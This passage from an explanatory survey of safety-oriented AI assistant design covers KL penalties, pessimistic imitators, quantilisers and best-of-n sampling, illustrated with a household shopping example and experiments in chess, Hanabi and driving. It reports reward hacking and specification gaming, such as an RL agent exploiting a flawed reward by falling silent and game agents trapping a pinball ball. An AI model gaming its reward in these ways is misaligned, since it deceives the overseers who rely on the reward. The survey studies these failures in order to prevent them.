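An accurate model of human teachers might have prevented this. If the default policy does something in only one conversation out of 22,000, a policy that always does it diverges from the default by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from real teachers. This is plausible, but they couldn't measure the divergence from real teachers or repeat the experiment with a perfect imitation. The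 reward was also flawed, so some of the damage might have happened anyway.

The experiment also doesn't establish the boldest step of the argument, that reward-seeking in general is simple enough for an optimiser to amplify. The optimiser amplified silence, a simple behaviour that still had some probability under the imitator, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. Mixtral also isn't an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the agents didn't need to wait for an unprecedented event. The evidence comes from six runs, after the researchers discarded a seventh in which the agent had learned to earn much less reward.

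### Total divergence and divergence per step

Longer conversations did not make the agents behave more normally, even though the same total KL budget had to cover more tokens. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, the 10-nat agents left about the same share of their replies empty, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty. Switching to silence uses budget only once, and a longer conversation gives the agent more time to benefit from it.

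The annual contract works the same way. Under the learned default, signing has a divergence of 3.95, which averages 0.08 a week over the year. That is less than the commuter's 0.11 for always driving, so a limit on the weekly average could easily miss it. A fixed coefficient may not help much either. With α at 1, the single penalty of 3.95 is small compared with the contract's inferred gain over the usual basket, which is 5 a week, or 260 over the year.

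A fixed limit on the total departure from habit also has a drawback, because an assistant that works for a household for years would eventually reach the limit, even if every departure were an improvement.

The learned default can also change in response to the assistant. Mixtral predicted more silence because the earlier silences were part of the conversation it was continuing. Similarly, if a model of the household counts the assistant's orders as the person's own choices, a few weeks with a new supplier will make that supplier look habitual. This is useful if the person is happy with the change, but if they aren't, the penalty no longer discourages the change just as it becomes established. Training the model only on choices the person made themselves would reduce this problem.

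### Learned defaults that are too confident

A policy learned by imitation can also assign too little probability to unfamiliar actions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied simulated robots with a default policy learned from expert demonstrations in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022). In each situation, a neural network predicted the average action and how much actions would vary around it. The predicted variance should have grown further from the demonstrations, but it collapsed to almost zero, so the network was most confident where it had no data.

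For the normal distributions in the experiments, the KL divergence includes the term (μ − μ0)²/(2σ0²), where μ and μ0 are the average actions of the robot and the default, and σ0² is the default's variance. If the averages differ by 0.1, this term is 0.5 when the variance is 0.01 and 50 when it is 0.0001. A small variance can therefore make the penalty large enough to force a robot to copy what is only a guess, and can also make training unstable.

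In one test, a simulated hand had to open a door. Rudner and colleagues compared defaults that had the same average actions and differed only in their estimates of the variance. Those average actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. When neural networks estimated the variance, learning with the penalty reduced the success rate to at most 20%. Neither using an ensemble of networks nor setting a minimum variance solved the problem. With a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows away from the data, the trained hand succeeded nearly every time.

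The household equivalent would be a family that moves to a new town while the learned default remains almost certain that they will use their old supplier. But making the default less certain brings back the problem Cohen and colleagues describe. Rudner and colleagues wanted their robots to explore freely in unfamiliar situations, which is fine in a simulation. A household assistant should often ask instead, and an ordinary probability distribution can't represent this because it must divide the full 100% among the available actions.

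### An imitator that asks for help

The repair that Cohen and colleagues propose is to use an anchor that leaves some of the probability unassigned. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, and works as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses about the person by their current weight, updating only on actions the person chose.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least a small fraction c of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
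3. Give each action the lowest probability that it has under any of the hypotheses kept.
4. With the remaining probability, ask the person to choose.

Suppose three hypotheses about the weekly shop remain.

| Action | First | Second | Third | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual basket | 80% | 75% | 78% | 75% |
| Cheaper substitutes | 19% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| New supplier | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
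| Annual contract | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask the person | – | – | – | 5% |

In an ordinary week the hypotheses nearly agree, so the imitator asks only 5% of the time. If a supermarket opened and the hypotheses gave the usual basket probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, the imitator would give that basket only 10% and would probably ask much more often. It never signs the contract, because at least one serious hypothesis gives signing zero probability. An equally weighted average of the three hypotheses would give signing a probability of 0.33%, and a policy of always signing would diverge from that average by only 5.7.

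If the correct hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. An assistant's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. The correct hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − c/w, where w is its starting weight. Setting c to w/100 makes this probability at least 99%.

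Always asking would satisfy the guarantee trivially, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit how often the imitator asks. They cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time. With n possible actions, the expected total is at most

n · (24/w + 12) / c³

Because this bound is finite, the imitator asks less often over time, though it may never stop. In the paper's toy example, an imitator picks kinds of restaurant for a travel agency's three fussy clients, starting with about half a million hypotheses. It asked around 487 times in 32,768 steps, which was roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The bound is very loose. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, it would be about 10^50 for this example.

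The guarantee also requires the correct hypothesis to be on the list at the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often infeasible. A larger list makes this more likely but lowers w, and the bound on asking grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. The full calculation is intractable for anything as complicated as a person, so Cohen, Bengio and colleagues have not tested the repair experimentally. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. The door-opening results are a reason to share their caution.

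### Approximations and replies

One part of the repair is easy to run. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm for getting safe outputs from a group of models when some of them might be malicious. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it abstains. With s = 1 and a single attempt, it produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule.

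The harder task is finding a manageable group of models that includes an accurate one. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, so their guarantee also depends on which models are in the group. They warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and the algorithm then often abstains. This should be less of a problem for an assistant choosing among four kinds of shopping order than for one writing an essay. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models that it identifies as unsafe for a particular task.

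*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that defers to trusted mentors instead of using an imitator. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor. With L at 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster would be enough to make it hand over, even if everything else were perfect. It also hands over at random, less and less often, to learn from the mentors. The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and its own optimising policy is never the first to cause a sufficiently simple kind of event. This is another theoretical design, since the ideal agent it builds on is incomputable.

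Pessimism about rewards is a different remedy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest reward estimate from an ensemble but leaves the reference policy unchanged, so it doesn't correct errors in a learned default policy.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter suggested checking the KL divergence at several scales. A silent conversation might look ordinary token by token but odd in a summary. Another objected that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it required steps they would never have taken. An assistant tied to human behaviour would miss such results, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept that their proposal could limit what a very capable system achieves. For example, a pessimistic imitator of the household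 would start to allow for the thousand price queries only if the person thought of the idea and chose it when asked.

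## Quantilised assistance

If an assistant subtracts a penalty for unusual behaviour from the inferred reward, a large enough inferred reward can always outweigh the penalty. A designer can instead set a hard limit on how much more often the assistant takes any action than a trusted policy would. A quantiliser does this by using the trusted policy as its base distribution and choosing at random from the best fraction q of that distribution.

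Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a base that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it.

The fraction q is a share of the base's probability, not of the number of actions. The quantiliser ranks actions by inferred reward and works down from the best until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, the quantiliser keeps only part of that action's probability. It discards the rest and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they sum to one. At q = 1, the quantiliser copies the base. As q approaches zero, it takes the best action that the base ever takes.

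In the weekly shop, the base is the default policy and q is 0.1. The annual contract and the new supplier have a combined default probability of 0.01, which leaves 0.09 for cheaper substitutes and nothing for the usual basket. Dividing these probabilities by 0.1 gives the third row of the table. The last two columns give the expected true reward per week.

| q | Usual basket | Substitutes | New supplier | Contract | If the contract is worth −100 | If it is worth 6 |
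|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.97 | 3.03 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −7.30 | 3.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −100 | 6 |

At q = 0.1, the household gets about 2 a week whether the contract is good or disastrous. With an assistant that maximises, it gets 6 if the contract is good and −100 if it is disastrous, so maximising does better on average only if the contract is more than about 96% likely to be good. Fifty weeks of shopping records can't justify that much confidence unless the assistant started with it.

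The table also illustrates a criticism in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the expected inferred reward from 3.03 to 3.30, but if the contract is bad, the true reward falls from 1.97 to −7.30. The value of q at which the agent fails depends on how likely the worst actions are under the base, which the designer may not know. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open whether a quantilising agent could adjust its own threshold as it gained experience.

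### The guarantee and its assumption

The quantiliser either discards an action or divides its base probability by q (the last action on the list may get less). So if π0 is the base and π_q is the quantiliser's policy, then for every action

π_q(a) ≤ π0(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be any function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over actions gives

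Σ π_q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a)·c(a)

A quantiliser with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of its base, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. In the weekly shop, harm is the amount by which the inferred reward exceeds the true one, and a disastrous contract has a harm of 106. Habit alone causes an expected harm of 0.0106 a week, and the quantiliser causes 0.106.

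An optimality theorem shows that no other policy with this protection gets more inferred reward than a quantiliser. Suppose a designer wants the assistant to do at most 1/q times the base's expected harm for every possible harm function. If the assistant took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base, it would break this rule under a harm function that was positive only for that action. The rule is therefore equivalent to capping the probability of each action a at π0(a)/q. Under that cap, the assistant gets the most inferred reward by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on, which is what a quantiliser does.

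Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the stated reward plus a hidden part. The designer assumes the hidden part averages at least −k over human demonstrations. If the hidden part is also never positive, the quantiliser's true return is at least its expected stated reward minus k/q. A related post, *when to use quantilization*, explains the assumption with the example of a teacher who may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves.

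The guarantee weakens if the hidden part can be positive. Suppose the usual basket has an unstated benefit of 5, perhaps because the children will eat everything in it, and the human model has wrongly attributed the family's preference for it to habit. The basket's true value is then 6. Acting out of habit earns about 5.2 a week, while the quantiliser never orders the usual basket and earns 2.1. Carey proves that allowing for hidden benefits of up to c lowers the guaranteed return by c·(1 − q)/q, which is 45 here. The case for quantilising rather than acting out of habit is therefore weakest when the habit contains an unstated preference.

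Carey also proves that a quantiliser isn't always the best compromise. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits are not, either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee. For example, if the household could cancel the contract and lose at most 2 of its inferred 6, a maximiser would guarantee at least 4. If neither is limited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee. An ordinary action may do great good in some respects and great harm in others, and a policy that changes the mixture can keep the harm while losing the good.

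### Average surprise and the worst-case ratio

The KL penalty and the quantiliser belong to one family, which uses the Rényi divergences. The divergence of order m is

D_m(π ‖ π0) = 1/(m − 1) · ln Σ π(a) · ( π(a)/π0(a) )^(m−1)

As m approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π0) over the assistant's own choices. As m grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio π(a)/π0(a) for any action. An assistant that maximises inferred reward minus a multiple of this logarithm is a quantiliser, because a quantiliser gets the most inferred reward for any given largest ratio. The multiple determines q.

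The KL penalty therefore limits how surprising the assistant's behaviour is on average, while quantilising limits how surprising it is in the most extreme case. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 1.63 from the default. A KL-penalised assistant with the same divergence signs the contract about 18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the quantiliser. The KL-penalised assistant has a higher expected inferred reward, 2.5 against 2.1, but if the contract is bad, the household loses about 17 a week.

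At order 2, the divergence is ln(1 + χ²), so the chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend lies between these extremes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty to select a language model's answers without retraining it.

A quantiliser also uses only the ranking of the inferred rewards. If the reward model scored the contract at 6 million instead of 6, the quantiliser would not sign it more often, so it avoids the weakness that KL penalties have with heavy-tailed errors. The designer doesn't need to know β either.

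The drawback is that the cap applies equally to every rare action, including good ones. At q = 0.1, the assistant uses the new supplier in only 10% of weeks, however strong its evidence that the supplier is better. A few conversations with the person might establish this beyond doubt, but the cap would stay the same until the designer changed q or the base.

### Habit or observed behaviour as the base

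A designer can quantilise over the default policy or over the person's observed behaviour. Quantilising over observed behaviour counts the reward twice, as does anchoring a KL penalty to that behaviour. With q = 0.1, the assistant could sign the contract ten times as often as the modelled person, or about 10.6% of the time. If the contract is bad, the household loses 8.3 a week.

However, those figures come from the model's prediction of the person, which includes the extrapolated 6. A real person who knew the contract was bad would never sign it. If the base captured this, the quantiliser wouldn't sign either. It would use the new supplier 53% of the time and buy substitutes otherwise, for a true reward of 2.5, more than it gets by quantilising over the default.

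Observed behaviour has a general advantage over habit as the basis for a quantiliser, because it reflects how the person responds to circumstances. Suppose someone habitually buys peanut biscuits in 20% of weeks but leaves them out when an allergic nephew visits. If the reward model ranks the biscuits highly, a quantiliser over habit may buy them every week, including when the nephew visits. One based on the person's behaviour during visits won't buy them in those weeks. Its guarantee is also more useful to the household, since it limits the assistant's harm relative to the harm the person does when paying attention.

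This works only if the base is accurate, and an imitator learned from limited data may not be. If the imitator assigned the contract a probability of 1 in 52, as in the earlier example of a learned default, the quantiliser would sign it 19% of the time. Observed behaviour is therefore the safer base if the designer can imitate it closely, but a prediction from the reward model is a poor substitute.

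### Experiments with human players

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a stated reward that differed from the true one:

- Mountain Car. A car must get out of a valley and reach a finish line quickly, but the stated reward is how far right it is at each step. The experimenter played 901 games by hand.
- Hopper. A one-legged robot should travel far without falling, but the stated reward is how far it leans forward at the ankle. The data contained 3,835 human attempts.
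- Video Pinball. The stated reward is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. An existing dataset supplied 380 games.

To build each quantiliser, Carey kept the human games with the highest stated reward and trained a neural network to imitate them. The fraction kept ranged from a half to a hundredth. Carey compared the quantilisers with a network that imitated all the games and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the stated reward.

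The reinforcement learners scored well on the stated reward and badly on the true one. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilisers got a higher true reward than these agents in all three tasks.

The quantilisers did less well against plain imitation. In the Hopper task, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but larger values of q gave little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation outperformed the baselines, but it outperformed imitation only in the Hopper task.

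The results also don't match the theory. The guarantee applied only to pinball, because that was the only task where the hidden part of the reward could never be positive, yet the quantilisers did best with the Hopper. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an ideal quantiliser, while these networks learned from a sample of games and only approximated one. The amount of data may have mattered too, since the top 1% contains about 38 attempts for the Hopper but only about four games for pinball.

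The comparison with imitation matters more for a household assistant, because copying the person is already an option. These experiments give good evidence that quantilising is safer than maximising a flawed reward, but only weak evidence that it improves on the person.

### Best-of-n sampling in language models

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers of language models use a similar method called best-of-n sampling. They draw n answers from a model, score each with a reward model and return the highest-scoring one. An answer can't be returned unless it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once in n attempts is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore caps an answer's probability in the same way as a quantiliser, with n in place of 1/q.

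With n = 10 in the weekly shop, the assistant signs the contract 0.1% of the time, the same rate as the quantiliser. It still orders the usual basket 11% of the time, because sometimes all ten draws are the usual basket. Its expected true reward is 1.9 if the contract is bad and 2.0 if it is good, slightly below the quantiliser's figures.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) showed that best-of-n is also close to the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and how often an answer beats one from the original model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that for long answers, under some assumptions about how each part depends on the part before it, best-of-n and KL-constrained training produce nearly the same distribution. The difference between limiting average surprise and limiting the worst case still matters in practice, because n has to grow exponentially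 with the length of the answer. If n grows as exp(0.1·m) for a length of m, an answer of length 100 needs about 22,000 draws, and a cap of 22,000 times the original model's harm gives little protection.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves steadily in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. Developers often see it rise and then fall as the selection favours answers that the reward model overrates. The quantiliser follows the same pattern in the weekly shop if the contract is bad, and the true reward is highest at a q of about 0.2.

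Because there is only one turning point, a developer can search for it. Khalaf and colleagues present an algorithm for this search and report that stopping at the turning point reduces reward hacking. But the algorithm needs examples whose true rewards are known, and a household assistant has few of these, especially for annual contracts.

Selecting from a base distribution doesn't correct the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n sampling but subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each answer's score, much like the standard errors subtracted in the earlier shopping example. A designer could combine this penalty with a quantiliser. The assistant would then rank the contract lower, and the quantiliser's cap would still apply if the uncertainty estimate was wrong.

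All this work uses a language model's own answers as the base. It supports the reasoning about selection, but it doesn't test whether a person's habits make a good base.

### Many choices in a row

The cap of 1/q applies to a single choice. If the assistant makes T separate choices, each can be 1/q times as likely as under the base, so a particular sequence can be (1/q)^T times as likely. At q = 0.1, a year of weekly shops could in principle multiply harm by 10^52.

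Such growth occurs only when the harm depends on the combination of choices. If each week's harm adds to the total, the total is at most ten times the base's. For example, the quantiliser would sign the contract in about 5% of years, compared with 0.5% for habit. But suppose the usual supplier drops any household that skips its basket four weeks in a row. A household following habit alone skips the basket 20% of the time, so it skips any given four weeks with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The quantiliser never orders the basket, so it is certain to lose the supplier after the first four weeks. That is 625 times the risk under habit, even though no single choice broke the cap.

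The assistant can avoid this by quantilising over whole plans. If it samples from the best tenth of four-week plans, it skips the basket in all four weeks only 1.6% of the time, exactly ten times as often as habit does. But the four choices now share one factor of ten, so the expected inferred reward is about 1.6 a week, compared with 2.1 for weekly quantilising and 1.2 for habit. With year-long plans, it falls to about 1.3. A designer would do better to plan over long periods only for choices whose effects build up, such as losing a supplier, and to treat the rest separately.

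A quantiliser might also hand its work to a different kind of agent. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantiliser is unlikely to delegate to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This works for a household whose members would almost never delegate in this way. But as more people hand their shopping to software, a base distribution learned from their behaviour would make delegation more likely, and the cap would restrict it less.

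### When the base has too little variety

A quantiliser can improve on its base only if the base sometimes does something better, so more accurate predictions of a person's habits make it more like an imitator. Suppose a very good model of one person predicts the usual basket with 99% probability. With q at 0.1, the assistant orders that basket 90% of the time, because the better actions together make up only a tenth of the top 10% it samples from. If the prediction rises to 99.99%, the assistant orders the usual basket 99.9% of the time.

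One reply is that what people do often depends on trivial details, such as which product they saw first or what they had just been thinking about. A designer could use the model to predict what the person would do if the list were in another order or followed a different conversation, and take the average of these predictions as the base. This restores some variety without adding actions the person would never take. The designer has to choose carefully which details to vary, because some of them matter. For example, averaging over weeks with and without the vegetarian sister would put meat back into the base for the weeks when she visits.

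Tasks that no human can do are harder for a quantiliser. Like a KL-penalised assistant, a quantiliser over human actions will never send the thousand price queries. If people would find a certain excellent plan one time in a million, an assistant that follows it half the time needs a q of about two in a million, which allows up to 500,000 times the base's harm. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where choosing among sampled answers works only if the original model is reasonably likely to produce good ones.

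A designer could add machine-generated plans to the base or define the base over outcomes. Either change allows new actions, but trust in the base then has to come from something other than the person's record. Leaving out new actions may not matter much for ordinary shopping, since people already take most of the useful actions occasionally, but it would matter for an assistant whose value lies in finding plans that nobody in the household would think of.

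### Conditioning a generative model

Designers could also get better actions by prompting a model for them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a model trained on human text and prompted to describe how a good and extremely capable person would do a task. It argues that quantilising adds little to this. Sampling from a smaller top fraction of the distribution makes the results more powerful, but also moves them further from the behaviour that made the base distribution trustworthy. It also requires more draws. Finding an answer in the top 1% takes about 100 on average, and finding one in the top 0.1% takes about 1,000.

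One reply in the comments says quantilisers are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from human behaviour, when the human behaviour is safe and the task needs little selection. The commenter adds that they aren't meant to make generative models safer, and suggests training a second model on the selected answers to avoid repeating the computation. Neither problem is severe for the weekly shop, which has four actions with known probabilities and needs no repeated sampling.

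The two methods are also mathematically closer than the objection suggests. A quantiliser's policy is the base policy conditioned on landing in the top fraction q. Conditioning on any event with probability q makes an action at most 1/q times as likely, so a prompt that worked as exact conditioning would have the same guarantee. But nobody knows how rare "an extremely capable shopper" is in the model's training data, or whether prompting the model conditions it at all. With a quantiliser, the designer chooses q and so knows that expected harm can grow by a factor of at most 1/q. This limit is useful only if the base policy's own expected harm is small, which a prompt can't establish either.

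## Working with people who expect familiar behaviour

Quantilisers and KL penalties protect a person when the inferred reward is wrong. Staying close to human behaviour can also help when the reward is right, because the people around an assistant have to predict what it will do. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Many rules for taking turns would work equally well, but the car would be dangerous if it followed a different rule from the other drivers.

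Games are useful for studying this because the score is known. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can learn by playing against copies of itself, which in principle leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee does not hold when players have to cooperate. Many conventions for cooperating are possible, but people use only a few. For example, a program that learned to communicate by talking to copies of itself would almost certainly not learn English.

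### Planning near human play

piKL chooses moves by the same formula as a KL-penalised assistant. The anchor is an imitation of human players, and the value of each move, which piKL estimates by planning ahead, takes the place of the reward. Planning is harder in Diplomacy, where seven players move at the same time, because the value of a move depends on what the others do. There, piKL considers up to 30 likely moves for each player. It repeatedly adjusts every player's policy to do well against the others, minus the penalty, and then plays its average policy.

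In chess, a model trained to imitate players rated 1900–1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding the search raised this to 54.3%. For players rated 1100–1199, accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the search helps more with stronger players because they plan more deeply. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the model with search also won more than 90% of its games against the imitation model alone, but when the penalty for departing from the imitation model was too weak, accuracy fell below that of imitation alone.

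In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues placed one piKL player among six copies of the imitation model. With a fairly strong penalty, piKL predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a mild penalty, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on accuracy. In a mixed pool of eight programs, its lead over the best search without a penalty was smaller, at 32.9% against 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. None of these games had human players.

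Bakhtin and colleagues tested their Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, with people. It models the other players as penalised, to varying degrees, for departing from human behaviour, but applies only a weak penalty to its own moves. Like AssistanceZero, it therefore uses the penalty mainly to predict people.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game had six people and one program. The people didn't know which player was the program. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

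| Program | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% | 4 |
| Best response to an imitation of people, trained without a penalty | 23% | 4 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% | 3 |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among participants with at least five games, but the gap between them and the best response is well within the margin of error. The gap between the best response and self-play is larger, which suggests that having a model of people mattered more than adding a penalty. In games among programs, Diplodocus had a clearer advantage, scoring 28–29% to the best response's 18%. Three human experts who judged the programs without knowing which was which all said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

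### The Hanabi experiments

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) compare assistants with and without a penalty more directly in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The two players give each other a limited number of hints and try to play five suits in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three failed plays end the game with a score of zero. Experienced players share conventions about what a hint implies, so an unfamiliar partner can easily mislead them.

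Hu and colleagues first trained an imitation policy on about 235,000 online games. They then built their regularised agent in three steps:

1. They improved the human model. piKL players with penalties of various strengths generated 250,000 games, all anchored to the original imitation. A new network learned to imitate these games, giving a model of players with different levels of skill.
2. They trained an agent to score well with that model. When comparing moves, the agent adds a small bonus for moves that the original imitation considers likely, which mostly decides between moves of similar value.
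3. They added piKL search during play, to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Here the anchor is the agent from the second step, so this penalty keeps the agent close to its own policy.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained an unregularised agent to score as highly as possible with the original imitation of people. It averaged 23.19 points with this simulated partner, while two copies of the partner averaged 19.72 together. They suspected the agent was exploiting flaws in the imitation.

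In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed skill each played with both agents and a human expert, in random order and without knowing which partner was which. The table gives their average scores.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the unregularised agent | With the regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
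| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The difference between the agents was not significant, and most of it came from the two newcomers. Among the other 54 testers, the regularised agent led by only about 0.1 points. Its score with real people also fell far below the roughly 23 points it had averaged with its own human model before the third step. The drop with real people is therefore not good evidence that leaving out the penalty caused overfitting.

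Experts did much better with each other than with either agent, but when paired with beginners, human experts did worse than both agents. A partner can behave like a human and still be unfamiliar if they follow another group's conventions.

In the second experiment, each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the agents and knowing which one they were playing with. The experts averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with the regularised agent and 21.21 over 111 games with the unregularised one (p = 0.097). They got a perfect score in 31.9% of games with the regularised agent and 22.5% with the unregularised one (p = 0.058). These p-values match the reported standard errors only if the tests were one-sided, testing only whether the regularised agent was better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11.

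This is mild evidence that the regularised agent was a better partner for experts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty helped, because the agents also differed in their human models and in whether they searched during play. Hu and colleagues didn't test each component separately because they couldn't collect enough human games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes an experiment that would help, in which several Hanabi agents start from the same imitation policy and train with penalties of different strengths. However, each agent then plays with that imitation policy rather than with a person.

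### Driving among human drivers

Driving raises the same problem with higher stakes. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars to reach a destination while driving among copies of themselves. They added a small penalty for departing from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of recorded human driving.

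In 10,000 new traffic scenes, cars trained with and without the penalty had fairly similar collision rates when driving among copies of themselves, 6.4% and 8.9%. Among replayed recordings of human drivers, the rates were 14.7% and 27.3%. The cars trained with the penalty reached their destination more often, 76.3% of the time against 67.4%, but also left the road more often.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) is a successor study that used far more simulated experience, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. It varied the amount of human data used to train the anchor. The table gives results among replayed human drivers.

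| Human data for the anchor | Collisions at fault | Left the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no penalty | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With half an hour of data, the regularisation penalty cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the cars left the road more often, so about the same share of trips ended safely. The collisions were also less severe. About 23% of the unregularised cars' at-fault collisions involved a speed change above 15 mph, compared with 2% for the regularised cars. On the 200 hardest scenes, the regularised cars' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

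These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from being predictable. The training objective rewarded arriving sooner, and the unregularised cars finished in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the regularised ones. Slowing down would probably reduce collisions even if nobody found the car easier to predict, so the penalty may have helped partly by correcting a reward that put too much weight on speed. Replayed drivers also can't react to the car, so they never brake when they see it coming or swerve because it has confused them.

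Both studies measure the penalty as the divergence of the human policy from the car's policy, the reverse of the order used for the weekly shop. As with training an imitator, a penalty in this order barely discourages the car from occasionally doing something no person would. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses the same order to keep human-like driving from one city while cars adapt to another. *SPACeR* (2025) uses the opposite order and also rewards actions that are likely under a model of human drivers.

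### Compatible chess partners without a penalty

An assistant can also adapt to a weaker partner without being penalised for unusual behaviour. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of chess in which each team has a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss decides which one makes each move. The weak programs imitate human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

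One strong chess program accounts for who might make each of the next two moves, predicts the other players' moves using models of them, and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. With a weak partner, it scored 66.5% of the points against a team led by Leela, a very strong chess engine. In ordinary one-on-one chess against Leela, it scored only 14%.

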